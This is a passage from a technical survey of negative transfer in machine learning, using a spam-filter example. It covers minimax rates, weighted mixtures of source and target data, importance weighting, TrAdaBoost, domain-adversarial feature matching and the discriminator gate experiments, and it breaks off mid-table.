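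In the simple case where η_P and η_Q never differ by more than δ, the ambiguity term is of order δ^(1+α). This does not depend on n_P, so even an unlimited source sample is worth no more than about δ^(−(2β+d)/β) target labels. With β = 1 and d = 2, that limit is 10,000 labels for δ = 0.1 and 625 for δ = 0.2.

Fan and colleagues also derive a rate for logistic regression, where the log-odds of label 1 are a weighted sum of the features. They assume normally distributed features and at most s non-zero coefficients among the target's d, and they let the source and target coefficient vectors differ in direction by an angle of at most Δ. Both vectors must have lengths within fixed limits. The minimax excess risk is then, again up to logarithmic factors in the sample sizes, the smaller of

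s log d / n_P + Δ² and s log d / n_Q.

Δ² appeared in the previous section as a term in an upper bound. The matching lower bound shows that no method can remove it without enough target data. Only the angle matters because a flat boundary through the origin depends on the direction of the coefficient vector, not its length.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10 of them are relevant to the target, so s log d is about 69. With 100,000 source examples and an angle of at most 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the source expression is 0.0007 + 0.01. A target-only method reaches the same value with about 6,500 labels. Ten times as much source data raises that number of labels only to about 6,900. Fan and colleagues achieve the rate with their Transfer Around Boundary rule, which uses the source only where the target estimate is close to 1/2.

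### Strength and tilt

Chen and Feng express the value of the source data as a function of how strong its labels are and how far its boundary tilts from the target's. In their notation, n and m are the numbers of target and source examples, and s is the strength of the source labels, not a number of coefficients.

The features in both domains are spread uniformly over a ball, and each domain has a flat boundary through the centre. An arrow perpendicular to the boundary points towards label 1, and a longer arrow means more decisive labels. The target's arrow has length 1. The source's arrow has a component of length s along the target's arrow, called the transferable strength when it is positive, and a sideways component of length at most τ, called the tilt. If s = 0.5 and the sideways component is 0.1, the source boundary is rotated by about 11 degrees. The minimax excess risk is of order

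[n + m s² / (1 + mτ²)]^(−1).

The table gives the source's contribution, m s²/(1 + mτ²), for s = 0.5.

| Source examples, m | τ = 0 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 227 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 2,475 | 25 |

So 10,000 source examples count as 2,500 target examples without tilt, but as about 25 when the tilt may be as large as 0.1.

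The theorem covers these values. It allows any strength and any tilt from 0 up to a fixed maximum for each, and the main restriction on the two maxima is that the label probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Maxima of 0.5 and 0.1 add up to less than 1, the length of the target's arrow, so they add no restriction beyond those the target already imposes. The theorem also requires at least two features, a minimum size for both samples, and an n of at least some multiple of log(e(n + m)); the logarithm is about 10 here. The theorem's constants depend on the class, so the figure of 25 is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

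The source's contribution can also be written as s²/(1/m + τ²). The 1/m term comes from sampling error in the direction of the source's arrow and shrinks with more source data, while the τ² term comes from the unknown sideways component and stays fixed. As m grows, the contribution therefore approaches s²/τ², which is 25 in the example.

No method can pass this limit, even with a source sample so large that the learner knows the source's arrow exactly. Suppose the learner also knows that s = 0.5 and that the tilt is at most 0.1. In two dimensions, the target's arrow could still lie 11 degrees to the left or right of the source's arrow. The source data have the same distribution in both cases, so only target labels can distinguish them. The number of target labels needed grows as one over the square of the angle between the two possible directions, so it is of order s²/τ².

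Tilt divided by strength corresponds to Fan and colleagues' angle Δ, and the two rates have the same form. Chen and Feng's result also covers sources whose strength is close to zero. When there is no tilt, it gives the constant missing from Cai and Wei's count. Labels with a 37.5% chance of flipping have strength s = 0.25, so 10,000 source examples are worth 10,000 × 0.25² = 625 target examples. In *Adaptive transfer learning*, Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021) had already found a similar condition for a more general relation between the domains, under which transfer helps only if the source sample size times the square of a strength parameter is much larger than the target sample size.

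### Why a rate cannot show negative transfer

The source never worsens the rate in any of these formulas, because the minimum is taken over all methods, including those that ignore the source. The negative transfer gap, by contrast, is defined for one particular method.

Suppose the provider gives every example equal weight and has ten source examples for each target example, with s = 0.5 and a sideways component of 0.1. The pooled data's arrow is the average of the two domains' arrows, weighted by sample size, and it points about 9.5 degrees away from the target's. If both samples grow in this proportion, the pooled classifier stays about 9.5 degrees off while a target-only classifier's error goes to zero. The negative transfer gap therefore eventually becomes positive, even though the source sample is still worth up to 25 extra target examples under the minimax formula.

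Even a method that achieves the optimal rate can cause negative transfer. Rates ignore constant factors, so a method's rate can still be optimal if its excess risk with a useless source is always twice what it would be without one. In that case, using the source increases the risk at every sample size.

The worst case can also understate how useful a source is. The class with tilt of up to 0.1 includes sources with no tilt, and a provider with such a source could gain as much from 10,000 source examples as from 2,500 target examples. The figure of 25 is what a method can guarantee when only the limit on the tilt is known.

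### The cost of not knowing the drift

Tuning a method to the correct γ, or to the correct strength and tilt, requires information that a provider rarely has. With one source, a method that lacks this information usually does only modestly worse. Cai and Wei construct a classifier that does not require the values of α, β or γ. It adds neighbours of a message until their labels favour one class clearly enough, and its guarantee matches the minimax rate with each sample size divided by log(n_P + n_Q).

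Chen and Feng's method, which checks a source-assisted classifier against target data, also comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rate without knowing s or τ, and the logarithmic factor disappears when the tilt is zero. For an arbitrary source, its excess risk is at most a constant times log(e(n + m))/n. With 1,000 target and 10,000 source examples, the logarithm is about 10, so this guarantee is about 10 times weaker than the target-only rate. By comparison, a source worth 25 target examples would enlarge the target sample by only 2.5%. It is not known whether any method can avoid the logarithmic factor.

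Not knowing how the domains are related can increase error much more when the learner must also choose a model class, for example by setting the width of a neural network. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh, 2023) first considers a fixed class, where a method can match the better of two guarantees without knowing how the domains are related. One guarantee comes from target data alone. The other comes from source data and includes the target excess risk of the source's best classifier. That excess risk changes with the class, as in the earlier example where a rule with one cut-off failed on the target and a rule with two cut-offs made no errors. A learner told which class transfers best could have an error that shrinks arbitrarily faster than that of any method that has only the samples.

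Choosing among many sources creates a similar difficulty. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) proves that no method can always match one that knows how useful each source is, even if every source has the same optimal classifier as the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe had shown this in 2022 for small samples from each source, and the new proof covers samples of any size. The number of sources it requires grows exponentially with the number of examples in each, so the result has little bearing on a provider with a handful of large sources. Hanneke and Xu conclude that better methods need information beyond the samples, such as which datasets are less contaminated.

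For estimating parameters instead of classifying, two sources are enough to cause trouble. Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, compare a learner's mean squared error with that of an oracle, an ideal method that knows a limit on each source's distance from the target. They define the intrinsic cost of adaptation as the worst-case ratio between the two errors for the best possible learner. With one source, the cost is at most logarithmic. With a fixed number of sources, two or more, it is of order

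max(n/(d·n₀), 1),

where n is the number of examples from each source, n₀ is the number from the target and d is the number of parameters.

The proof places two source parameters on a line, at distances g₁ < g₂ from zero. If the target parameter is 0, the source at g₁ is closer to it. If the target parameter is g₁ + g₂, the source at g₂ is closer. The source data are the same in both cases, so the learner has to rely on the n₀ target examples, which leave a squared error of order 1/n₀ along the line. The oracle uses the closer source and can reach an error of order d/n. With d = 10 parameters, n₀ = 100 target examples and n = 100,000 examples from each source, the learner's error can be about 100 times the oracle's, up to constants. More source data increase the ratio because they reduce only the oracle's error.

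Cai and Wei found no such penalty for classification with a fixed number of sources, where their method again loses only a logarithmic factor. Chakraborty and Maity attribute the difference to Cai and Wei's setting, in which every source shares the target's boundary, so a poorly chosen source is weak but doesn't mislead. When sources can mislead, knowing their order from closest to furthest reduces the penalty, and Chakraborty and Maity give an estimator that uses this order.

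## Training on a weighted mixture of source and target data

Instead of giving the new user the existing filter, the email provider can train a new one on both sets of messages. The training method then minimises a weighted sum of two averages,

(1 − u) × (average loss on target examples) + u × (average loss on source examples),

where the source weight u lies between 0 and 1. Plain pooling gives every message equal weight, which makes u equal to n_P/(n_P + n_Q), or about 0.952 for 1,000 source messages and 50 target messages. Setting u to 1/2 gives the two samples the same total weight, whatever their sizes. At a fixed u, more source messages make the source average more precise but do not make it count for more.

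### Local votes

With unlimited data, a flexible method would learn the Bayes classifier of the mixture distribution (1 − u)Q + uP. Let p_Q(x) and p_P(x) be the densities of messages with features x in the two domains. In the mixture, such messages have density (1 − u)p_Q η_Q + u p_P η_P with label 1, and (1 − u)p_Q(1 − η_Q) + u p_P(1 − η_P) with label 0. The Bayes classifier picks the label with the higher density, so it predicts spam when the difference is positive:

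(1 − u) · p_Q(x)(2η_Q(x) − 1) + u · p_P(x)(2η_P(x) − 1) > 0.

The label margin is 2η(x) − 1, which ranges from −1 for mail that is certainly wanted to 1 for mail that is certainly spam. Chen and Feng define a domain's local vote as its density times its label margin. The mixture's local vote is the weighted sum of the source and target votes.

Suppose a message has a density of 1 in both domains, η_Q is 0.6 and η_P is 0.35. The target vote is 0.2 and the source vote is −0.3, so the mixture vote is

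0.2(1 − u) − 0.3u = 0.2 − 0.5u.

The mixture favours marking the message as spam, as the target does, when u is below 0.4. At 0.4 it favours neither option, and above 0.4 it favours delivering the message.

In general, let r be the size of the source vote divided by the size of the target vote at a point where they have opposite signs. The target's label survives as long as 1 − u is greater than ur, so it flips at the source weight

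u = 1/(1 + r).

In the example, r is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.4. Plain pooling with ten source messages per target message gives u = 10/11, so the label flips wherever the opposing source vote is more than a tenth of the target vote.

The ratio r is the product of a density ratio, p_P/p_Q, and a ratio of margins. A source with a small total weight can therefore still determine the label at a point where its examples are dense. Chen and Feng give an example with a source weight of 1/3, opposing margins of equal size and a source density three times the target's. The source's weighted contribution is then 1.5 times the target's, so the label flips, as it does at that point for any source weight above 1/4.

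Where the domains agree on the more likely label, the same mixture can make that label easier to learn. If η_Q is 0.55 and η_P is 0.80, with equal densities and equal weights, the mixture's probability of spam is 0.675. Distinguishing 0.675 from 1/2 takes about a twelfth as many labels as distinguishing 0.55 from 1/2.

### One weight for every kind of mail

A single source weight applies to all messages, so lowering it to protect one kind of mail also reduces how much the source helps with other kinds. The table adapts a three-point example from Chen and Feng. The new user gets equal amounts of three kinds of mail, and both the new user and the existing users label each kind with complete consistency.

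| Kind of mail | Share of target | Share of source | New user's label | Existing users' label | r | Flips at u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotions | 1/3 | 1/2 | spam | wanted | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Newsletters | 1/3 | 1/6 | spam | wanted | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Invoices | 1/3 | 1/3 | wanted | wanted | – | never |

The existing users disagree with the new user just as strongly about newsletters as about promotions. The predicted label for promotions flips at a lower source weight only because promotions are more common in the source.

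The flip profile gives the target excess risk that could come from all messages whose labels have flipped or tied at a given u. Here it is zero when u is below 0.40, 1/3 when u is between 0.40 and 0.67, and 2/3 when u is above 0.67. A method that learns the mixture perfectly still delivers the flipped messages, so transfer becomes negative with enough target labels, as in the pooling example of the previous section.

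### From mixture error to target error

A filter trained on a finite sample also makes mistakes that raise the mixture risk, and these can raise the target risk far more. At u = 1/2, the mixture vote for newsletters has the same sign as the target vote but only a quarter of its size, so delivering all the newsletters would add 1/12 to the mixture risk and 1/3 to the target risk.

Chen and Feng's conversion curve gives, for each amount of excess risk on the mixture, the largest excess risk on the target that is compatible with it. To construct the curve, they imagine the worst possible classifier. It first makes all the mistakes that cost nothing on the mixture, which here means delivering the promotions. It then makes the mistakes with the highest target cost per unit of mixture cost. At u = 1/2, the curve therefore starts at 1/3 and rises by 4 for each unit of mixture excess until the newsletters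 are used up. It then rises by 1 per unit as the classifier starts blocking invoices. A filter within one percentage point of the best possible mixture risk could have a target excess risk of 37 points. (Chen and Feng state the curve for the hinge loss, a smoother measure of error on which a classifier's excess is twice as large.)

If the source has the same Bayes classifier as the target, no messages are flipped, but the target excess risk can still be much larger than the mixture excess risk. Where the domains agree, the mixture vote is at least 1 − u times the target vote, so the target excess is at most 1/(1 − u) times the mixture excess. With plain pooling of 1,000 source and 50 target messages, this limit is 21 times the mixture excess. If the source has the same densities as the target but label margins only a twentieth as large, the mixture vote is 2/21 of the target vote everywhere,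 and one point of excess risk on the mixture means 10.5 points on the target.

Two mixtures can also share the target's Bayes classifier but give very different guarantees on target risk. Chen and Feng mix a target with each of two sources at equal weight. One source's margins are three times the target's, and the other's are half the target's with the opposite sign. The mixtures' margins are therefore 2 and 1/4 times the target's, so both mixtures have the same Bayes classifier as the target. But an excess hinge risk of 0.05 on the mixture guarantees an excess target risk of at most 0.025 with the first source and 0.20 with the second. If target data alone guaranteed at most 0.10, only the first source would improve the guarantee.

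The second source could still be useful at a lower weight. Reducing u from 1/2 to 1/3 halves its multiplier from 4 to 2. With 50 target and 1,000 source examples, however, it also raises the largest weight on any one example from 1/100 to 1/75, and sampling error tends to grow with that weight. Which value of u gives the better guarantee depends on the size of both effects. Plain pooling minimises the largest weight but flips every label once the source sample is at least twice as large as the target sample.

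When the boundary is continuous, some messages lie so close to a flip that the multiplier has no upper limit. The guarantee still holds if there are few such messages. Suppose that messages retaining less than a fraction ε of the target vote add at most about ε to the target risk. The other unflipped messages add at most t/ε, where t is the mixture excess. Setting ε = √t makes both terms √t, so a mixture excess of 0.0001 allows a target excess of 0.01, up to constants, in addition to the flip profile.

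### Importance weights

The provider can also give source examples different weights. The usual correction for covariate shift weights each example by the density ratio w(x) = p_Q(x)/p_P(x). Averaging w(x) times the loss over the source then gives the average loss over the target, if the label probabilities given x are the same in both domains. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) uses this property to estimate prediction error for missing values from observed ones.

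In the earlier example, a rule with one cut-off, learned from source data, had a 54% error on the target. In the source, 90% of examples lay below 0.5, compared with 10% in the target, so the weights are 1/9 below 0.5 and 9 above it. With these weights, the method learns the cut-off that suits the target, and its error falls to 6%. But a tenth of the examples now carry most of the total weight. As a result, 1,000 weighted source examples carry about as much information as 123 unweighted ones, by the usual formula (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares).

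A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. In this example, any power above 1/2 makes the method select the right cut-off, and a power of 0.75 makes the 1,000 examples worth about 176 instead of 123. The best power depends on how different the domains are, how noisy the labels are and how wrong the model is, none of which the provider knows. In their paper on covariate shift, Zhang and colleagues object that tuning a single power ignores uncertainty about how much correction is right, and use model averaging instead.

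Differences between the source and target in features irrelevant to the label can inflate the weights for no benefit. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) instead computes the weights on a learned representation of the features. It proves that, with a suitable fixed representation and under further conditions, this gives a lower expected target risk once the sample is large enough.

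None of this corrects a disagreement about labels. Density weights replace p_P with p_Q in the source vote, so r becomes the ratio of margins alone. In the table of three kinds of mail, r becomes 1 for both promotions and newsletters, so both flip at u = 1/2. Promotions therefore flip at a higher source weight than before, but newsletters flip at a lower one, because the density weights double the influence of source newsletters that carry the wrong label for this user.

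Weights that depend on the label as well as the features could in principle correct for posterior drift too. The discriminator gate, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey of negative transfer, estimates such weights. But if no existing user ever marks a promotion as spam, the source has no promotions labeled spam to give more weight to. Even if the weights are exact, weighting can then at best discard the source's promotions.

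### TrAdaBoost

*Boosting for Transfer Learning* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2007) introduces TrAdaBoost, an algorithm that uses the target labels to find source examples that conflict with the target data. It extends AdaBoost, which trains a series of classifiers, increases the weights of the examples each one gets wrong, and combines the classifiers by a weighted vote. TrAdaBoost treats target examples in the same way but reduces the weight of a source example when a classifier gets it wrong.

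Each of its N rounds has the following steps:

1. Train a classifier on all the source and target examples with their current weights.
2. Compute its weighted error ε on the target examples alone, which must be below 1/2.
3. Multiply the weight of each misclassified target example by (1 − ε)/ε.
4. Multiply the weight of each misclassified source example by β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln n_P / N)).

The final classifier combines only the classifiers from the second half of the rounds, by which time the conflicting source examples should have little weight. With 10,000 source examples and 100 rounds, β is about 0.70, so a source example that ten classifiers misclassify keeps about 3% of its original weight. When the target error is 0.2, the weight of each misclassified target example quadruples.

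In the three-kind example, the early classifiers would fit the source's labels and deliver promotions. The source's promotions would be classified correctly and keep their weight, while the new user's would be misclassified and gain weight. Once the new user's promotions outweighed the source's, the classifiers would start blocking promotions, and the source's promotions would begin to lose weight. TrAdaBoost can therefore change the balance between the domains for one kind of mail without changing it for the other kinds.

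Dai and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight text classification tasks and one mushroom classification task. The source and target had different subcategories of each class in the text tasks and different stalk shapes in the mushroom task. The base classifier was a support vector machine, which learns a score from the features and predicts a label from the score's sign. The table shows the error rates on the four tasks where pooling did harm and on one of the five where it helped.

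| Task | Target labels only | Pooled | TrAdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars or aviation | 13.1% | 19.2% | 9.6% |
| Real or simulated vehicles | 14.0% | 21.9% | 11.9% |
| Organisations or places | 42.3% | 44.0% | 31.5% |
| Edible or poisonous mushrooms | 12.7% | 13.5% | 7.1% |
| Recreation or talk newsgroups | 22.2% | 12.7% | 8.0% |

TrAdaBoost had the lowest error of the three on all nine tasks. Its proper target-only baseline is AdaBoost, but Dai and colleagues report that AdaBoost hardly improved on a single support vector machine, so the first column is a reasonable substitute. On cars and aviation, the negative transfer gap was about +6 points for pooling and −3.5 for TrAdaBoost.

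These results do not guarantee that TrAdaBoost will improve on AdaBoost. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, since the quality of the source data is uncertain. They prove that the weighted error on the source examples over the second half of the rounds goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, but this can happen either because the method has learned from the source or because it has stopped using the conflicting parts.

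The algorithm can also discard useful source data. Al-Stouhi and Reddy (2011), in *Adaptive Boosting for Transfer Learning Using Dynamic Updates*, show that source examples lose influence even when every classifier labels them correctly. Suppose the target examples have total weight W and the classifier's weighted error rate on them is ε. The correctly classified target examples keep their total weight of W(1 − ε), and the update raises the total weight of the misclassified ones from Wε to W(1 − ε). The target weight becomes 2W(1 − ε), which is greater than W when ε < 1/2, so the source's share of the combined weight shrinks.

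With 10,000 source examples, 200 target examples and a target error of 10% in every round, the ratio of target weight to source weight grows by a factor of 1.8 per round, starting at 0.02 and passing 1 after seven rounds. In a run of 30 rounds, only the classifiers from the fifteenth round onwards count towards the final vote, and by then the source has only about 1% of the total weight. Al-Stouhi and Reddy multiply the source weights by 2(1 − ε) in each round, which cancels this growth but keeps the penalty for misclassified source examples.

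A regression version of TrAdaBoost shows the usual dependence on n_Q. In an experiment in *ISTRBoost* (2022), it did worse than its baseline without transfer when the target's share of the training data was increased from 35% to 63%.

### Checking a source-assisted classifier against target data

Chen and Feng's selector produces one source-assisted classifier and then uses separate target data to determine whether to keep it. They analyse the selector in the flat-boundary setting of the previous section, with unknown strength and tilt.

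The method splits the target sample into four parts and the source sample into two. It uses one part of each to estimate the source's strength. If the estimate is not clearly positive, the method returns a support vector machine trained only on another part of the target sample. Otherwise it trains one on fresh source and target examples, weighting each source example by the estimated strength. At a strength of 0.5, a source example has half the weight of a target example.

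The rest of the target sample provides a rough estimate of the target boundary, with a band around it whose width is of order √(log(e(n + m))/n) for n target and m source examples. At every point of a fine grid outside the band, the source-assisted machine must agree with the rough estimate by a sufficient margin; otherwise, the method returns the target-only machine. Inside the band, where the target data are inconclusive, the source-assisted machine's boundary is unrestricted.

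With high probability, an accepted classifier can differ from the target Bayes classifier only in a band around the boundary. The share of messages in this band is proportional to its width. Each mistake there adds an excess risk that is also at most proportional to the width, because η_Q is close to 1/2. The total excess risk is therefore at most of the order of the width squared, which is the previous section's guarantee for an arbitrary source. It can be far lower with a good source.

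This guarantee limits the damage but does not rule out negative transfer. In Chen and Feng's example split, the target-only machine trains on about a quarter of the target labels. Since excess risk is of order 1/n here, a provider with a useless source could have roughly four times the excess risk of a machine trained on all the target labels. The guarantee also assumes that the target fits the flat-boundary model. The check is impractical because its grid spacing is (n + m)^(−3), which means on the order of 10^24 points for two features and 11,000 examples. Chen and Feng do not offer an efficient alternative with the same guarantee.

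The simulations therefore test a simpler rule, which chooses the source weight by cross-validation on the target sample. It uses the source only if this lowers the average held-out loss by more than 0.01. The features lie around two spiral arms separated by a curved boundary, and there are 50 target examples. In the main comparison, 1,000 source examples have the same boundary rotated by up to 180 degrees.

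With no rotation, pooling performed nearly as well as the best weight chosen in hindsight, and cross-validation also did substantially better than training on target data alone. At 90 degrees, pooling did worse than using no source data, while cross-validation sharply reduced the source's weight. At 135 degrees, cross-validation selected the target-only machine in all 100 runs that Chen and Feng examined in detail.

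At 135 degrees, the fixed weights failed in different ways. With equal total weights, the two votes nearly cancelled over large areas, and predictions there changed from one training sample to the next. Pooling gave the source 20 times the target's total weight, and the classifier made the same wrong predictions across training runs. Where the source's margin is exactly opposite to the target's, the pooled vote is about −0.9 times the target vote, so the mixture favours the wrong label with nearly the strength of the target vote. Low variation between training runs is therefore no evidence that a pooled classifier suits the target.

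### When source labels are reversed

Suppose the provider buys messages from a company that codes wanted mail as 1 and spam as 0. These data become highly informative only after someone reverses the labels. Chen and Feng prove that no choice of nonnegative weights can fully make up for leaving the labels as they are, at least for support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, which measures similarity between examples by their distance.

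In their setting, one label is more probable everywhere in the target, and the opposite label is more probable everywhere in the source. The learner knows that the domains are opposed but not which label the target favours. A simple rule takes the majority label in the source sample and predicts the other one. With m source examples, its worst-case excess risk is at most

(5/8) · 0.19^(m/2).

For the support vector machine, consider the rare event that every example in both samples carries the label that is wrong for the target. The fitted score is a sum of positive bumps around the examples, each multiplied by a nonnegative weight and by the example's label, coded as +1 or −1. If all the labels are the same, the score has that sign everywhere. Adding a constant to the score doesn't help, because the best fit is then a constant with the same wrong sign. Whatever weights the learner chooses,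 and even if it knows that the source is reversed, the machine predicts the wrong label. With n target examples, its worst-case excess risk is therefore at least

½ · (1/4)^n · (19/20)^m.

With 5 target and 20 source examples, this lower limit is about 0.00018, more than 4,000 times the reversal rule's upper limit of about 0.00000004. The ratio grows exponentially with the size of the source sample as long as the target sample is at most half that size.

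Both figures are tiny, so the theorem does not show that careful weighting performs badly in absolute terms. Plain pooling does much worse in the same example, because it would usually predict the wrong label almost everywhere and have an excess risk of about 0.5. The proof also depends on every source example having the wrong label. When some have the right label, a method could keep only those, and Chen and Feng leave open whether that would work as well as reversing the labels in their tilted-boundary setting.

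## Matching source and target features

Feature matching changes the messages' features so that a classifier can no longer distinguish source messages from target messages, whereas weighting changes only how much each source message counts. Most feature-matching methods need no target labels, so the email provider could apply them as soon as the new user's mail starts to arrive.

### Domain-adversarial training

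The best-known method is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It has three parts:

- A feature extractor turns each message x into a list of numbers, z.
- A label classifier predicts from z whether the message is spam.
- A discriminator predicts from z whether the message came from the source or the target.

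Training uses labelled source messages and unlabelled target messages, and works on the quantity

(label loss on source messages) − μ × (domain loss on all messages),

where the domain loss measures the discriminator's mistakes and μ sets how much matching counts. The extractor and the label classifier change so as to lower this quantity, and the discriminator changes so as to raise it. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator lets one ordinary training run do both. It passes features forward unchanged, but multiplies the error signal by −1 on the way back. The discriminator therefore gets better at separating the domains, while the extractor moves towards features that make them harder to separate.

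Ganin and colleagues derived the method from the Ben-David bound. Minimizing the label loss lowers the source risk, and the discriminator's error rate ε gives an estimate of the divergence, 2(1 − 2ε), which falls to zero when the discriminator does no better than chance. The bound's remaining term, the joint error λ, depends on target labels, so the training objective omits it.

In a small demonstration, the source data formed two interlocking crescents, one for each label, and the target data formed the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units misclassified part of the target. A DANN of the same size classified both domains perfectly. The rotation was modest, and both domains had equal numbers of each label.

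### Matched features under the wrong label

Suppose each message has a single feature. Half of the source messages are wanted mail at position 1 and half are spam at position 2. Half of the target messages are spam at position 3 and half are wanted mail at position 4. A rule that blocks everything between 1.5 and 3.5 makes no mistakes in either domain.

An extractor can match the two domains by leaving source positions unchanged and subtracting 2 from every target position. This moves target spam to 1, where the source's wanted mail is, and target wanted mail to 2, where the source's spam is. The discriminator can then do no better than chance, and the label classifier is perfect on the source, but it mislabels every target message. The extractor could instead replace each target position x with 5 − x, which would align spam with spam and wanted mail with wanted mail and make every prediction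 correct.

| | Source error | Discriminator error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching, cut-off at 1.5 | 0% | not applicable | 50% |
| Subtract 2 from target positions | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Replace target position x by 5 − x | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The last two rows have the same training objective value, so the training data gives no basis for choosing the right match. A target-only filter with one labelled message from each cluster would make no errors. The wrong match has a negative transfer gap of 100 percentage points against that baseline.

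Zhao and colleagues give a continuous example of this failure. Their source features are uniform between −1 and 0, their target features are uniform between 1 and 2, and one interval rule classifies both domains perfectly. Shifting the two ranges so that they coincide raises the joint error from 0 to 1. The matching creates boundary drift that was absent from the original features.

Matching also does not correct existing boundary drift. In the earlier example, the source boundary is at 0.6 and the target boundary is at 0.5, but the features already match. A discriminator would therefore perform at chance throughout training, and DANN would return the provider's existing filter.

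### Unequal class proportions

Suppose now that 50 out of 100 source messages are spam, but only 20 out of 100 messages in the new user's mail, the target domain, are. If the matched features have the same distribution in both domains, 50 of the 100 target messages must fall in the region of feature space that source spam occupies. At least 30 of those 50 are wanted messages, and a label classifier that is perfect on the source will block them.

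The argument holds for any classifier on perfectly matched features. It must predict spam equally often in both domains, so its source and target errors add up to at least the difference between the two shares of spam. Zhao and colleagues prove a related limit that also covers imperfect matching. Let d_Y be the distance between the two domains' label distributions and d_Z the distance between their distributions of extracted features. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If d_Y is at least d_Z, then

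source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

The proof compares true labels with predicted ones. Predictions depend only on the extracted features, so the predicted labels in the two domains are at most d_Z apart. Within a domain, the distance between true and predicted labels is at most the square root of the error there. Going from the source's true labels to its predictions, across to the target's predictions and on to the target's true labels gives

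d_Y ≤ √(source error) + d_Z + √(target error),

and the bound follows because (√a + √b)² is never more than 2(a + b). It still holds if each domain has its own extractor.

This lower bound can be much too low, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. With spam shares of 50% and 20% and perfect matching, it puts the sum of the errors at 3.7% or more, while the counting argument gives 30%. In their sliding example the classes are balanced, so the lower bound is zero, although the errors add up to 100%.

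When class proportions differ, the bound shows that better alignment raises the lower limit on the joint error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from this that better alignment means worse joint error, but the actual error may already be well above the limit and need not rise. Matching can still do worse than using the source classifier unchanged. In the earlier clinic example, the share of ill people fell from 50% to 10%, and the source rule erred on 15.9% of people in both populations. After perfect matching, the two errors must add up to at least 40%, so a classifier that keeps its 15.9% error on the source has a target error of at least 24.1%.

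*DIRL* (2020), which adapts robot vision from simulation to the real world, lists two limits of matching overall feature distributions. Labels can swap between classes, and unequal class proportions can mix the classes together.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on four pairings of three digit datasets whose class proportions differ. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This agrees with the theory, but other effects of long training could produce the same curve. They report a similar pattern on datasets they had deliberately unbalanced.

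### The discriminator gate

Wang and colleagues point out that DANN treats every source example as useful. If a source message has a label that no comparable target message would have, the extractor still has to match it with something in the target, and the label classifier then gives those target messages the wrong label.

Their remedy, the discriminator gate, gives each source example a weight. The discriminator receives the label as well as the features, and estimates the probability D that such a pair came from the target. The weight is

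D / (1 − D),

which, for an ideal discriminator trained on equal numbers from each domain, equals the density of that pair in the target divided by its density in the source. A pair that is four times as common in the source has D = 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. If the new user marks every promotion as spam, a source promotion with the label "wanted" should get a weight close to zero.

The gated network also uses these pairs for matching, so the extractor has to align features together with their labels. Unlabelled target examples enter with a dummy label. Without labelled target examples, the discriminator has no target pairs to learn from, and the gate has little information to use.

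### Wang and colleagues' experiments

The experiments, first released in 2018, cover eight transfer tasks in four image datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Source and target |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | house numbers to handwritten digits |
| Office-31 | 31 | Webcam to DSLR, Amazon to DSLR, DSLR to Amazon |
| Office-Home | 25 | art, clip art or product images to real-world photographs |
| VisDA | 12 | renderings of 3D models to real images |

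The Amazon images in Office-31 come from the retailer's website, and the other two domains are photographs from a webcam and an SLR camera. The source and target in these datasets are often fairly similar, so Wang and colleagues corrupted the source to make negative transfer easier to observe. They distorted each source image with probability ε_x, by rotation, flipping or speckles, and independently replaced its label with probability ε_y, choosing the new label at random. The two probabilities are equal in most runs, and "noise" below means their common value.

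Half of the target images were for training and half for testing. All the training images were available without labels, and a chosen share also had labels. In this version of DANN, the label classifier trains on those labelled target images as well as on the source images. Each accuracy is an average over five runs. A positive gap still means that transfer did harm.

The table shows results for transfer from Amazon to DSLR, with gaps in percentage points. Adding each gap to DANN's accuracy gives the target-only accuracy.

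| Target labels | Target-only accuracy | DANN gap, no noise | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.7 | Noise 0.9 | Gated gap, noise 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3–4% | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 | −10.0 |
| 10% | 50–51% | −28.4 | −4.4 | +1.2 | +18.4 | +1.6 |
| 30% | 79–80% | −1.5 | +6.5 | +8.9 | +28.4 | −0.9 |
| 50% | 89–90% | +4.6 | +12.1 | +18.8 | +23.2 | −1.2 |

With 10% of the target labels, DANN's gap rises from −28.4 to +18.4 points as the noise increases. With 50% of the labels, the gap is +4.6 points even when the source is uncorrupted. With 50% of the labels and a noise level of 0.9, the gate raises accuracy from 65.4% to 89.8%.

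The target-only baseline does not use the source, so its accuracy should be the same in every column. It varies by about a point, which roughly measures the chance variation. The gated gaps of +1.6, −0.9 and −1.2 are therefore close to zero, and under heavy noise the gate mainly stops a bad source from lowering accuracy. On the uncorrupted source, with 50% of the labels, the gate changes DANN's gap from +4.6 to −4.1, so there the model also benefits somewhat from the Amazon images.

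In a wider comparison, Wang and colleagues fixed the noise at 0.7 and the labelled share at 10%, with at most three labelled target images per class. They tested eight methods, including six deep networks that they also tested with the gate added.

| Method | How it uses the source | Average gap | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCA | projects both domains into a shared space | +13.2 | – |
| KMM | reweights source examples | +6.2 | – |
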